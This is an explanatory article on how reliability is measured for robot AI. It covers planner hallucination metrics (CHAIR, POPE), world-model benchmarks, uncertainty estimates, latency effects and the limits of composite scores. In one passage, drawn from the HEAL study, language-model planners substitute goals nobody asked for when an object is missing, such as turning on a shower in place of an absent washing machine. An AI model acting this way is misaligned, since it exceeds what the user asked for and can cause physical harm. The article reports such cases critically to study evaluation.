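In a robot's plan, a hallucination is usually an object that isn't there, such as a dishwasher in a kitchen without one. In a predicted video, it is an event that wouldn't happen, such as a bowl rising with a gripper that has missed it. In question answering, the word often means a wrong answer where "I don't know" would have been right. Researchers report all of these as percentages, but with different denominators.

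| What the rate counts | Out of |
|---|---|
| Absent objects that the plan names | All objects that the plan names |
| Absent objects that the plan names | All absent objects that the tester asks about |
| Failed attempts that the predicted video shows as successes | All failed attempts |
| Wrong answers | All questions that the system did not answer correctly |

The last of these rates, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread. Suppose one system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines to answer 5. Of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, it got 15 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 75%. Another system answers 40 correctly, also gets 15 wrong and declines 45, so its rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. But when they do answer, the first system is right 84% of the time and the second only 73%. Subtracting the hallucination rate from 1 therefore doesn't give the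 probability that an answer is correct, and would rank these two systems in the wrong order.

Some hallucination scores measure quality instead of counting errors. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores predicted video in eight-frame segments. It takes four measures of quality (similarity of image features, depth, motion and sharpness), rescales each to between 0 and 1, and subtracts their average from 1. A score of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that 20% of the objects, frames or events are false.

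### A plan without hallucinations can still be wrong

The language model in a household robot often only turns an instruction into goals, such as "washing machine: on", and other software works out the arm's movements. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on this step, using tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

The test creates mismatches between the task and the scene in four ways. It adds an absent object to the instruction, removes an object that the task needs, renames the objects in the scene with synonyms, or swaps the whole scene for an unrelated one. This produces 2,574 prompts. The models received each scene as a written list of objects, so the test does not cover vision errors.

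The main measure, CHAIR, comes from research on image captions:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of all objects mentioned}} .$$

The table shows it for two of the models in VirtualHome.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Absent object added to the instruction | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| Needed object removed from the scene | 20.4% | 7.6% |
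| Objects renamed with synonyms | 17.0% | 22.6% |
| Unrelated scene | 38.5% | 36.8% |

A planner that names almost no absent objects in ordinary scenes may therefore name many when the task doesn't match the scene. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to current planners, but the problems with the measure itself apply to any planner.

One problem is again that the result depends on the denominator. Chakraborty and colleagues also report POPE, the share of absent objects the tester asks about that appear in the output. With unrelated scenes in BEHAVIOR, Gemma-2-9b hallucinated about four times as much as Llama-3-8B by CHAIR (73.1% against 17.8%), but about equally by POPE (19.7% against 18.3%). Short plans can cause such a gap between the measures. If a plan names four objects and three are absent, CHAIR is 75%, but if those three are among 15 absent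 objects the tester asks about, POPE is only 20%.

A bigger problem is that neither measure checks whether the plan makes sense. In one *HEAL* example, the instruction was to turn on the washing machine, but the scene didn't have one. The planner's goal was to turn on the shower instead. The shower existed and could be turned on, so the plan contained no hallucination, but a robot that carried it out would have flooded the laundry or wasted water. In another example, the planner noted that there was no cat to pick up and told the robot to pick up trousers instead.

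When a needed object is missing, the right response is to refuse or return an empty plan. Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often five of the larger models did this in VirtualHome, counting only outputs without hallucinations. When the scene was unrelated to the task, the share was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17% for Mistral Large. When only one needed object was missing, the shares fell to 20%, 6% and 3%. So even if a checker confirms that every object in a plan exists, the probability that the plan is right could be anywhere from 3% to 74%, depending on the model and the kind of mismatch.

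The same gap appears in ordinary scenes. On the unchanged VirtualHome prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.0%, but only about 24% of the goals it listed were in the reference solution, and it found only about half of the reference goals. The comparison counts every departure from the reference as an error, much as behavioural cloning treats departures from a demonstrator's actions, so some of the goals counted as wrong may have been harmless or even sensible.

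A plan can also contain a hallucination and still be fine. One instruction was to put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but there was no printer. The planner included not touching the printer as a goal, which counts as a hallucination but can't cause harm. Another planner wrote "bucket" for an object the scene listed as a "pail", which also counts as a hallucination. That mistake would stop software that needs the exact name, but a person would understand it.

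Checking for absent objects still helps reject some bad plans, because a robot can't switch on a machine that doesn't exist, but passing the check doesn't show that a plan is good.

### Realistic video and useful predictions

A world model predicts what will happen next, often as video, from the current image and either the robot's actions or an instruction. If it predicts well, a robot could try out an action in the model before making the movement. A predicted video can look good without being good enough for this purpose.

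In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 14 world models on both counts. They computed 16 measures of video quality, including sharpness, smoothness of motion, depth accuracy and how closely the arm follows its true path. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 100 and called the unweighted average, $\frac{1}{16}\sum_i m_i$, EWMScore.

The 16 measures often give conflicting results. Veo 3.1, a commercial video generator, scored 0.66 for image quality and 0.12 for the accuracy of the arm's path. Ctrl-World, which predicts video from robot actions, scored 0.35 for image quality and 0.48 for path accuracy. A plain average lets a high score for image quality offset a low one for path accuracy, which is a general weakness of composite scores.

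EWMScore agreed well with the ratings of 70 human annotators, with a correlation of 0.825 (1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship). Its correlation with how useful the generated videos were for training a policy was lower, at 0.600, and its correlation with success at planning actions was only 0.360.

In the planning test, the world model generated a video of the task from the first image and the instruction, a second model inferred the movements that would produce that video, and a simulated robot carried them out. No world model scored above 20% on adjusting a bottle or 35% on pressing a bell. The policy π0.5 scored 77% and 66% on the same tasks.

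The correlations of 0.600 and 0.360 come from only those two tasks and six of the world models. With six points, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.4 to 0.95 for the first and −0.6 to 0.9 for the second. The data therefore don't establish that EWMScore predicts planning worse than it predicts human ratings, but they also give no reason to use it as a measure of good decisions.

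Later tests on a physical robot add to the doubt. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *WorldArena 2.0* that world models' task success in one simulator correlated with their success in another, but much less with their success on the real robot. CogVideoX, for example, completed 2% of its planned attempts in the LIBERO simulator. On the two real-robot tasks, it completed 50% on one, the highest rate of any model on that task, and none on the other.

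Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* that the right test of a world model depends on its use. Measuring realism is reasonable if the goal is realistic video. Choosing between actions requires knowing what would happen if the robot took each one in its current situation, including actions it would not normally take. A model can be bad at predicting this even if it is good at predicting what usually follows in its training videos. For example, if nearly all those videos show successful grasps, the model can learn to predict that the bowl will rise whenever the gripper closes, even when the gripper has missed the bowl.

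### Why a world model that ranks policies can't score an action

World models are already used to test policies. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the world model predicts the next image, and the policy chooses its next action from that prediction. At the end, a person or a vision-language model judges whether the predicted video shows a success. Many such runs give a predicted success rate without moving a robot.

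Shang and colleagues tried this with five versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data. The success rates predicted with Ctrl-World correlated strongly with those in the simulator, while the rates predicted with Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less strongly. Both world models consistently overestimated success.

Tu, Wang and colleagues reported a much more encouraging result in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026). They built a world model called HF-WM and trained it partly on altered actions, such as a gripper opening too early, so that it would learn to predict failures. They tested it on six policies that had each run in the same 90 sessions on real robots. HF-WM generated a video of each session from the first image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged the video. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average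 of 2.41 percentage points, or about two sessions in 90.

That result is impressive for anyone choosing among the six policies, but it doesn't provide a probability for a single action.

**Errors in single sessions can cancel out.** Suppose a policy succeeds in 45 of 90 sessions and the world model also predicts 45 successes, but only 25 of them are the same sessions. The predicted success rate is exactly right, but the model is wrong about 40 of the 90 sessions, which is little better than tossing a coin. A correlation between real and predicted success rates over six policies has six data points, however many sessions were run. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) states that its own correlation covers seven averages of 300 trials each, not the individual trials. Correlating success rates across policies is the usual standard in the field. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), for instance, treats this correlation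 as a key measure of how well a world model evaluates policies.

**Predictions can correlate highly with true success rates and still have large errors.** *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models on eight policies, each with 300 starting positions in LIBERO. One of them, a fine-tuned version of the video model Wan2.2, had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator. But it predicted success rates of 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% for the three best policies, when the true rates were 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0%. The best policy got the lowest prediction of the three. PrimeSim's own world model had a correlation of 0.99 and no error above 7 percentage points.

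The errors don't even have a consistent direction that a single correction could fix. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same pattern in a baseline model, which showed completed tasks after failed grasps. The line that best fits the baseline's predictions is 0.919 times the true success rate plus 0.087, so a policy that always fails would get a predicted success rate of nearly 9%. Extra training on the outcomes of different actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

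**Two policies can share an error that one action can't escape.** Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the true average results of two policies and $\hat J_A$ and $\hat J_B$ the predicted ones. The error in the predicted difference is

$$(J_A - J_B) - (\hat J_A - \hat J_B) = (J_A - \hat J_A) - (J_B - \hat J_B) .$$

If the world model underestimates both policies' success rates by 30 points, predicting 50% and 30% instead of 80% and 60%, the right-hand side is zero and the ranking is still correct. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) show in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* that a policy's total error is a weighted average of the model's mistakes over the states and actions the policy visits. Policies that visit similar states can therefore have similar errors.

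Ariq and Ahmad checked this with 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, running and walking. The world model ranked the policies well, with rank correlations of 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking. They then compared the model's errors in single episodes, starting two policies from the same position each time. If the errors were shared here too, the model's errors for the two policies would be correlated. The average correlation was only 0.007 for running and 0.090 for walking. Ariq and Ahmad explain that the two policies soon follow different paths and encounter different model errors. Two candidate actions for the same moment may well diverge in the same way.

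**A policy's average success rate doesn't show how well it will do in the current conditions.** In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object a little, that lowered a policy's success rate. They then repeated the changes in seven world models. On the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin, 95.2% of the predicted changes in success rate were too small. The models also misjudged how often a policy failed by choosing the wrong goal and how often by carrying out a movement badly, with average errors of 16 to 34 percentage points. A world model like this would be least reliable when the bowl is just outside the region that the policy can handle, which is when the robot most needs a warning.

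A robot could estimate an action's probability of success by generating, say, 20 videos that start with that action and counting how many end in success. If 18 do, the estimated probability inside the world model is 0.9. Checking whether this matches the real probability requires comparing such estimates with the outcomes of real episodes, using calibration error, Brier score and AUROC as for any other forecaster.

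When a robot chooses the action with the best forecast, having more options makes it more likely that the chosen action's forecast is too high. In Ariq and Ahmad's walking task, the loss from relying on the policy the world model ranked highest rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalized scale when the number of candidates went from 8 to 32. In the running task, the loss was tiny and fell.

Tu and colleagues adapted HF-WM to LIBERO and used it to choose actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed four action chunks, HF-WM predicted the next 16 steps for each, and another model scored the predicted videos. The robot carried out the chunk with the highest score. Over 90 tasks, the success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. HF-WM may not be the reason the gain was small, since all four proposals may have been poor or the scoring model may have scored them badly. But the correlation of 0.983 across policies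 did not translate into a comparable ability to pick the right action.

### World models that report their own uncertainty

Some world models come with an estimate of how far to trust each prediction. *HaWMPO* trains a separate network to predict its hallucination score for use when there is no recorded video to compare with. The network takes the predicted frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the episode. Its output can flag doubtful stretches of video, but it isn't a probability, because the score it predicts is an average of quality measures.

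Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, do estimate probabilities. Their method, C3, works on the compressed representation in which the video model makes its predictions. It divides each predicted frame into small patches with several values each, and a predicted value $\hat x$ counts as accurate if it lies close enough to the true value $x^*$:

$$|\hat x - x^*| \le \varepsilon .$$

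An added network takes the video model's internal features as input and outputs the probability that each value is accurate to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In one version, the developer fixes $\varepsilon$ before training. In another, the user can set it for each prediction. A third version divides the errors into ranges and outputs a probability for each.

Training uses the Brier score or a form of negative log-likelihood, both proper scores. The method needs only one run of the video model. Many other uncertainty methods need several runs or copies, which takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters.

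Mei and colleagues trained C3 on Bridge, a collection of real robot recordings from 24 environments, and report low calibration errors on held-out recordings. The confidence estimates were less good at telling large errors from small ones. The correlation between confidence and error should be negative, and it was −0.373 with a fixed tolerance and −0.172 with an adjustable one. The version with error ranges gave a positive correlation at first, because its training data contained too few large errors, and −0.130 once the analysis left out the ranges for large errors. The constant forecaster is the extreme case, with low calibration error but no ability to tell large errors from small ones.

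Maps of the confidence values are nonetheless informative. In one predicted video, a green object appears in the gripper out of nowhere while the robot reaches for a pot, and C3 marks that area as uncertain. It also marks a nonexistent carrot that the robot seems to pick up. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 episodes under unfamiliar conditions, ten each with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and attachments on the robot's hand. In the examples they show, uncertainty is again high where the video is wrong. They caution that the theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only for data like the training data, and that the model may fail to track uncertain areas in long videos.

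Even perfect confidence values of this kind would not equal the probability that an action succeeds. Suppose a predicted video shows the bowl landing in the drawer, but in reality it catches on the edge and falls. The cabinet, the table and most of the arm look the same either way, so only a few values in the frame, those around the bowl, are wrong. Averaging the confidence over the whole frame would barely reflect that area, even though it shows whether the action succeeded.

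High uncertainty can be just as misleading. When the arm hides part of the scene, C3 correctly marks the hidden area of the image as uncertain, but that uncertainty may have no bearing on the grasp. Multiplying the patches' confidence values doesn't help either, because neighbouring patches tend to be right or wrong together.

A developer could instead use the same training method to estimate the probability that the predicted video and the real episode agree on whether the bowl ends up in the drawer. That would require a record of actions and their real outcomes, including many failures, which are scarce in robot datasets. The resulting probability would also measure whether the forecast is correct rather than whether the action succeeds. If the forecast is failure and the probability that it is correct is 0.9, the action's chance of success is 0.1.

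## How does response time change whether an action is right?

An action can be right when the camera captures the scene but wrong by the time the arm moves. Latency is the time between capturing an observation and having an action computed from it. It does little harm in the drawer task because the bowl stays still while the robot computes. But if someone slides the bowl along the table during that time, the gripper goes to where the bowl used to be. An action's success probability therefore depends on the robot's computer and network connection as well as the policy and the scene.

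Latencies vary widely between policies. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLA models on the same robot computer. Without optional speed-ups, the fastest took 77 milliseconds (ms) to produce an action chunk and the slowest took 6.3 seconds. Model size explained only 9% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). The number of sequential computing steps mattered much more. The slowest model, VLA-0, generates its actions as 208 tokens, one after another.

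Speed-ups cut the latency of π0.5 from 318 to 44 ms. One of them, compiling the model into a single program for the graphics chip, also changed the model's actions slightly and could flip a gripper command. A faster version of a policy therefore needs its own reliability test.

### Most simulators wait for the policy

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Reflex*, point out that most simulated benchmarks supply an image and then pause the world until the policy has computed its actions. A policy that needs six seconds can therefore get the same score as one that needs a tenth of a second. *RAVEL* (2026), which presents a faster way to generate actions, uses two benchmarks of this kind because they measure manipulation skill separately from speed. That is a sensible use, but the resulting success rate applies only when the world pauses for the policy.

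*RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a policy's response time matters on 60 simulated tasks with time limits. In one, the robot must press an emergency stop within three seconds of a warning. The benchmark saves the simulator's state when the policy receives its image and measures how long the policy takes to respond. It then restores that state and runs the simulation for that long, plus a small fixed delay for the controls, before the new actions take effect. The table gives the share of episodes completed within the time limits.

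| System | World pauses | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, trained on 45 of the tasks | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| OpenWAM-α, trained on the same tasks | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, controlling the arm through software tools | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm through software tools | 19.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of the four when the environment pauses until it responds, but the lowest when the environment keeps moving. No single correction for latency would convert the paused scores into the real-time scores, since π0.5 keeps about 80% of its successes and GPT-6 Astra keeps about 16%.

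### A tenth of a second on two tasks

Latency can cause failure when a target moves, as well as when time is limited. Wen and colleagues studied moving targets in their four LIBERO tasks. The robot drops a package into a moving basket (release), puts a bowl on a moving plate (set-down), picks up a bowl from a moving cabinet (grasping) or opens a drawer in a moving cabinet. Each target travels around a closed loop at a constant speed of up to 0.2 metres per second (m/s).

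They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, another VLA model, with added latencies of 0 to 250 ms and 200 episodes per setting. Each episode's time limit grows with the robot's waiting time, so a slow robot doesn't fail just because it runs out of time.

The first tests used synchronous execution, in which the robot carries out part of an action chunk, stops, and waits for the next chunk. With almost motionless targets, a latency of 200 ms changed the success rate of π0.5 by only a few percentage points. When the targets moved at 0.1 m/s, a latency of 100 ms cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on set-down, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on grasping.

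Latency can also harm one action in an episode without affecting another a few seconds earlier. In the release task, averaged over all target speeds, π0.5 picked up the stationary package every time, even with 200 ms of latency. But among the episodes in which it released the package, the success rate fell from 80% to 58%.

### Old images and a stop-and-go arm

Wen and colleagues separate two causes. One is that the robot acts on old images, and the other is that its arm keeps stopping.

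The age of the image is called staleness. Suppose the robot executes $H$ actions from each chunk, and computing a chunk takes $L$ control steps. The first action begins $L$ steps after the image, the next $L+1$ steps after it, and the last $L+H-1$ steps after it. The average is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(L+i) = \frac{H-1}{2}+L .$$

In these tests the robot executes $H=5$ actions between observations and a control step lasts 50 ms, so a latency of 100 ms makes $L=2$. The average staleness is 4 steps, 2 from executing several actions per observation and 2 from latency. In those 200 ms, a target moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm. Even with no latency, the average staleness would be 2 steps, in which the target travels 1 cm.

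For set-down, the centre of the bowl has to end up within 3 cm of the centre of the plate, so 2 cm of plate movement uses up most of the tolerance. The release task leaves much more room for error because the basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide. The delay also varies around the average within a chunk. The first action is based on an image that is 100 ms old and the fifth on one that is 300 ms old, by which time the plate has moved 3 cm.

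Pauses matter most when the robot has to keep up with a moving object. With $H=5$ and $L=2$, the arm stands still for two of every seven steps. At a latency of 200 ms, the pauses cut π0.5's average speed toward the moving basket by 34%. *RAPAC-DP* (2026) tested synchronous execution on a physical robot. The robot succeeded in 63.3% and 86.7% of attempts on two ordinary grasping tasks, but never caught a cube on a moving conveyor belt, because the cube kept moving during every pause.

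Asynchronous execution removes the pauses by computing the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. In the "lazy" version, the robot requests a new chunk as late as it can without having to stop. It then skips the first $L$ actions of the new chunk, whose time has already passed. The average staleness is the same as in synchronous execution, so comparing the two shows the effect of the pauses. On the release task at 0.1 m/s and 200 ms, lazy execution raised the success rate of π0.5 from 48.5% to 81.5% and that of MolmoAct2 from 57.0% to 92.0%. GR00T N1.7 improved only from 30.0% to 32.0%.

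In the "continuous" version, the robot starts a new computation as soon as the last one ends. It uses only $L$ actions from each chunk, so the average staleness is $L + (L-1)/2$ steps. With a latency of one step, that is 50 ms, compared with 100 ms for a synchronous robot that computes instantly but takes a new observation only every five steps. On set-down at 0.125 m/s, continuous execution with a 50 ms latency succeeded in 70.0% of episodes, while synchronous execution with no latency succeeded in 51.5%. Lower latency therefore doesn't always increase the chance of success, even for the same policy and task.

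Wen and colleagues also ran MolmoAct2 on a physical arm, which had to drop a small bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s. With a latency of 267 ms, the arm succeeded in two of five attempts with synchronous execution, four of five with lazy execution and five of five with continuous execution. Five attempts per setting is a very small sample, but the three methods ranked in the same order as in the simulations.

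### Predicting the success rate at a new latency

Testing every combination of latency, speed and execution mode would take far too many episodes. Wen and colleagues therefore fitted a model based on a simple idea, which is that latency makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. Let $S_0(v)$ be the success rate at target speed $v$ with synchronous execution and no latency. The success rate in another setting is then approximately

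$$S(v) \approx S_0(\lambda v), \qquad \lambda = 1 + a\left(\frac{s}{s_0} - 1\right) + b\,w .$$

Here $s$ and $s_0$ are the average staleness in the new and reference settings, and $w$ is the number of steps the arm stands still per executed action. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ measure how sensitive a policy is to old images and to pauses on a given task.

For π0.5 on set-down, $a$ is 0.33 and $b$ is 0.32. A latency of 100 ms doubles the staleness from 2 steps to 4 and adds two idle steps per five actions, so $\lambda = 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 \times 0.4 = 1.46$. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s becomes as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s would be without latency. For grasping, $a$ is 0.23 and $b$ is 0.07, so $\lambda$ is only 1.26. Latency affects opening the moving drawer almost entirely through pauses, with $a=-0.03$ and $b=1.41$.

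Fitted to results at 0, 100 and 200 ms, the model predicted those at 50, 150 and 250 ms with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Chance variation in the measurements alone would produce an error of about 4 points, so the fit is good.

It needs a lot of data, though. The full fit uses seven success curves, each with nine speeds and 200 episodes per speed, or 12,600 episodes for one policy on one task. A lighter version uses one complete curve and one point from each of two other settings, or 2,200 episodes. At least one of the three settings must be synchronous with some latency, because otherwise the data can't separate pauses from staleness. The lighter version's median error was 7.7 points for π0.5 and 11.1 for MolmoAct2.

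The model works less well for GR00T N1.7, whose fitted $a$ on set-down is −1.00, which would mean that older images help. This policy did worse with an almost motionless plate than with the fastest one, probably because it is sensitive to where the plate starts, so the assumption that a faster target is harder fails.

Wen and colleagues used the model to choose an execution mode for several combinations of computer and network. With the best mode for each, π0.5 succeeded in 95.0% of set-down episodes at 0.075 m/s when the latency was that of a nearby graphics card (38 ms), and in 41.5% when it was that of a distant server (218 ms). The model had predicted 92.3% and 46.1%. These predictions are close to the measured success rates, but like the constant forecaster's, they are the same for every episode with the same setting and target speed.

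### How much asynchronous methods recover

In asynchronous execution, the arm moves while the robot's next action is being computed, so the image used for the computation no longer shows where the arm is, even if nothing else in the scene has moved. Plain asynchronous execution can therefore fail on LIBERO's ordinary tasks.

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four remedies on those tasks with SmolVLA, a small VLA model. Under plain asynchronous execution, the model's success rate fell from about 61% with no delay to 10–12% with a delay of 20 control steps. Real-time chunking fixes the actions that the robot will carry out during the computation and generates the rest to fit them. With this method, success fell from about 75% to about 20% over the same range of delays. A version that trains the policy to do this had a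 success rate of 25% or 33% at the 20-step delay, depending on the delays used in training.

A2C2 was the most robust of the methods that a real robot could use as tested. It adds a small network that corrects every action using the latest image, and it fell only from about 70% to 58%. VLASH, which gives the policy the robot's expected future position, stayed near 55%, but in this test it received the true future position, which a real robot wouldn't have. The remedies can also add computation time. Real-time chunking added 64.5 ms (16%) to the computation of each chunk.

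*DelayOPSD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identified a reason why training on demonstrations is not enough. It compared the actions that SmolVLA computes from an old image with those it computes from a current one. With a delay of ten steps, the squared difference was about 70 times as large in the policy's own failed episodes as in the demonstrations. A test that uses only demonstrations would miss most of the harm from delay.

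Their method trains the policy on its own delayed episodes. A teacher copy receives the image from the moment the new actions take effect, and a student copy learns to match the teacher's output from the older image and the actions already under way. At a delay of ten steps, this raised the success rate on LIBERO from 70.4% to 78.7% for SmolVLA and from 86.6% to 95.9% for π0.5. With synchronous execution, SmolVLA reached 83.4% and π0.5 reached 97.6%.

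On a physical arm, plain asynchronous execution succeeded in 46% of 100 trials, synchronous execution in 59% and the trained policy in 62%. The trained policy's gain over plain asynchronous execution was 16 points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 30. The trained policy also took less time per successful trial than synchronous execution, 29.5 seconds compared with 40.7.

Switching to asynchronous execution alone may not help. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, ran policies of four sizes on RoboTwin, which they changed so that the world no longer pauses. Without special training, the asynchronous version did slightly worse than the synchronous one at three sizes and equally well at the fourth. With training on outdated inputs, it did better at all four, by 1.0 to 5.9 points, but with 250 episodes per setting, differences this size could be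 due to chance.

### Averaging over the possible delays

A robot's latency is rarely constant. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) lists network transmission, file access, competition for memory and the scheduling of other programs as sources of delay besides the policy's own computation. If $D$ is the delay, the success probability is an average over its possible values:

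$$P(Y=1\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_d P(D=d\mid h_t,a_t)\;P(Y=1\mid h_t,a_t,D=d).$$

How often a robot's actions succeed depends on the distribution of its latency, not just the mean. Suppose one robot always responds in 200 ms, and another responds in 100 ms 90% of the time and in 1,100 ms the other 10%. Both have a mean latency of 200 ms. If an action succeeds 95% of the time when it starts within 500 ms and never when it starts later, the first robot succeeds 95% of the time and the second 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. If the limit is 150 ms instead, the first robot always fails, while the second still succeeds 85.5% of the time. A formula that subtracts a penalty for mean latency can't give the right success rates in both cases.

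The effect can be smaller when success declines gradually. Under plain asynchronous execution, Kim and colleagues measured success rates for π0.5 on LIBERO of 97.6% with no delay, 94.3% with a delay of five steps and 86.6% with ten. A robot with no delay in half its episodes and ten steps in the other half would succeed in 92.1%. It would have 39% more failures than a robot with a constant delay of five steps, although the mean delay is the same. On Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks, the rates were 91.5%, 70.7% and 49.0% with delays of zero, two and four steps. Success there falls almost linearly with delay, so an even mix of zero and four steps would give 70.3%, nearly the same as a constant delay of two.

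These calculations assume that the delay is constant within an episode. Kim and colleagues leave varying delays, which may well be common, for future work. Xu and colleagues ran each model on 24 images from a single episode. In four of the 19 configurations, the number of tokens depended on the scene, and latency varied by 12% to 122%. Slow images may do no harm while the arm crosses empty space, but they could ruin the episode if they come just before the robot releases the bowl over a moving plate. This is why the delay's distribution in the formula depends on $h_t$ and $a_t$. Once the chunk is ready, the robot can measure the actual delay and use it instead of the average.

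Estimating confidence also takes time. One approach generates many action chunks for the same image and checks how much they agree. In *ChunkTrust* (2026), computation took an average of 21 seconds per episode, out of 48 seconds in total, for a method that generates 20 chunks per decision. Averaging over several rewordings of the instruction also requires extra runs of the policy.

Waiting for a confidence estimate changes the robot's chance of success. Suppose a program estimates that π0.5 succeeds in 71.5% of set-down episodes at 0.1 m/s, which is correct in tests without latency. If the program takes 100 ms to produce that estimate and the robot waits for it, the success rate falls to 40.5%, so the estimate is 31 points too high. Developers therefore need to calibrate confidence estimates on episodes in which the estimating program runs at its real speed.

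## Can the measures be combined into one reliability score?

Adding or multiplying success rates, hallucination rates, prediction scores, sample efficiency and latency produces a composite score that can help a buyer choose between robots. But the score can't give the probability that a robot's next action is right, because two robots can match on every measure and still differ in that probability.

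### Two robots with the same measures

Suppose two robots each attempt the drawer task 1,000 times. Each succeeds in 900 attempts and hallucinates in 50, for instance by planning around an object that isn't there. The first robot fails in all 50 of those attempts, while the second succeeds in all 50 because its hallucinations never affect the task.

| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, success | 0 | 50 |
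| Hallucination, failure | 50 | 0 |
| No hallucination, success | 900 | 850 |
| No hallucination, failure | 50 | 100 |
| Success rate without a hallucination | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Success rate with a hallucination | 0% | 100% |

Both robots have rates of 0.90 and 0.05, so any formula that uses only these two rates must give both the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. Adding measures such as latency, number of demonstrations and video scores doesn't help if the robots also match on those.

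The missing quantity is the share of attempts with both a hallucination and a success. If $s$ is the success rate, $h$ the hallucination rate and $j$ this joint share, then

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{no hallucination}) = \frac{s-j}{1-h} .$$

The two rates only limit $j$ to a range, here from 0 to 0.05. The range grows as the rates get worse. With a success rate of 60% and a hallucination rate of 30%, the chance of success when there is no hallucination could be from 43% to 86%.

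Multiplying the success rate by the share of attempts without a hallucination gives 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, which would mean 145 failures in 1,000 attempts. The first robot had 100 failures, and these already include its 50 hallucinations, so the product counts them twice. For the second robot, the product lowers the score for hallucinations that did no harm.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

The simplest composite is a weighted sum. EWMScore, for example, averages 16 video measures with equal weights. In any weighted sum, a robot can make up for a low score on one measure with a high score on another, at a rate set by the weights.

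*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Mind2Act World, a set of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. "Mind" tasks test memory and need only simple movements. "Act" tasks come with explicit instructions but require precision or good timing. "Mind2Act" tasks combine both in one longer job, such as assembling meals from a conveyor belt. The overall score gives Mind2Act half the weight and the other two groups a quarter each.

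The table shows scores for π0.5 and for InternW0, a policy that combines control with a world model. The scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. The last column uses different weights.

| | Mind | Act | Mind2Act | Weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | Weights 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| π0.5 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 6.1 |

InternW0 leads with the official weights, but π0.5 leads if Mind2Act gets more than 75% of the weight and the other two groups split the rest equally. Huang and colleagues give Mind2Act extra weight because a robot is useful when it completes whole jobs. By the same reasoning, a buyer who cares only about whole jobs could give Mind2Act all the weight and choose π0.5. Nobody can tell from the test results alone which weights are right.

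A benchmark can also weight its measures less visibly, through the way it rescales them before adding them. *RoboPhys-3D* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four world models on 50 measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One measure counts unintended collisions when a simulated robot carries out the movements in a predicted video. No collisions give a score of 1 and 68 give a score of 0, so a robot that collides seven times still scores 0.90. The limit of 68 comes from the evaluated videos, so adding a world model that leads to many more collisions could raise the limit and shrink the differences between the other models' scores.

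The world model CogVideoX has the best collision score in this comparison, 0.965, better than the 0.939 for true recordings. But its combined score for task success is about a sixth of the recordings' score. Wang and colleagues point out that cautious behaviour can look safe without completing the task. In an average, the good collision score partly makes up for the task failures.

### When is a product a probability?

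A high score on one measure can hide a low score on another, even when the scores are multiplied. For example, scores of 1.0 and 0.5 have almost the same product as two scores of 0.71. A product still seems stricter than a sum, since a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero.

For two events $A$ and $B$, the probability that both happen is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) .$$

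The second factor has to come from cases in which $A$ happened. Separate tests usually don't provide it, so people multiply the two overall rates instead, which is correct only if the events are independent.

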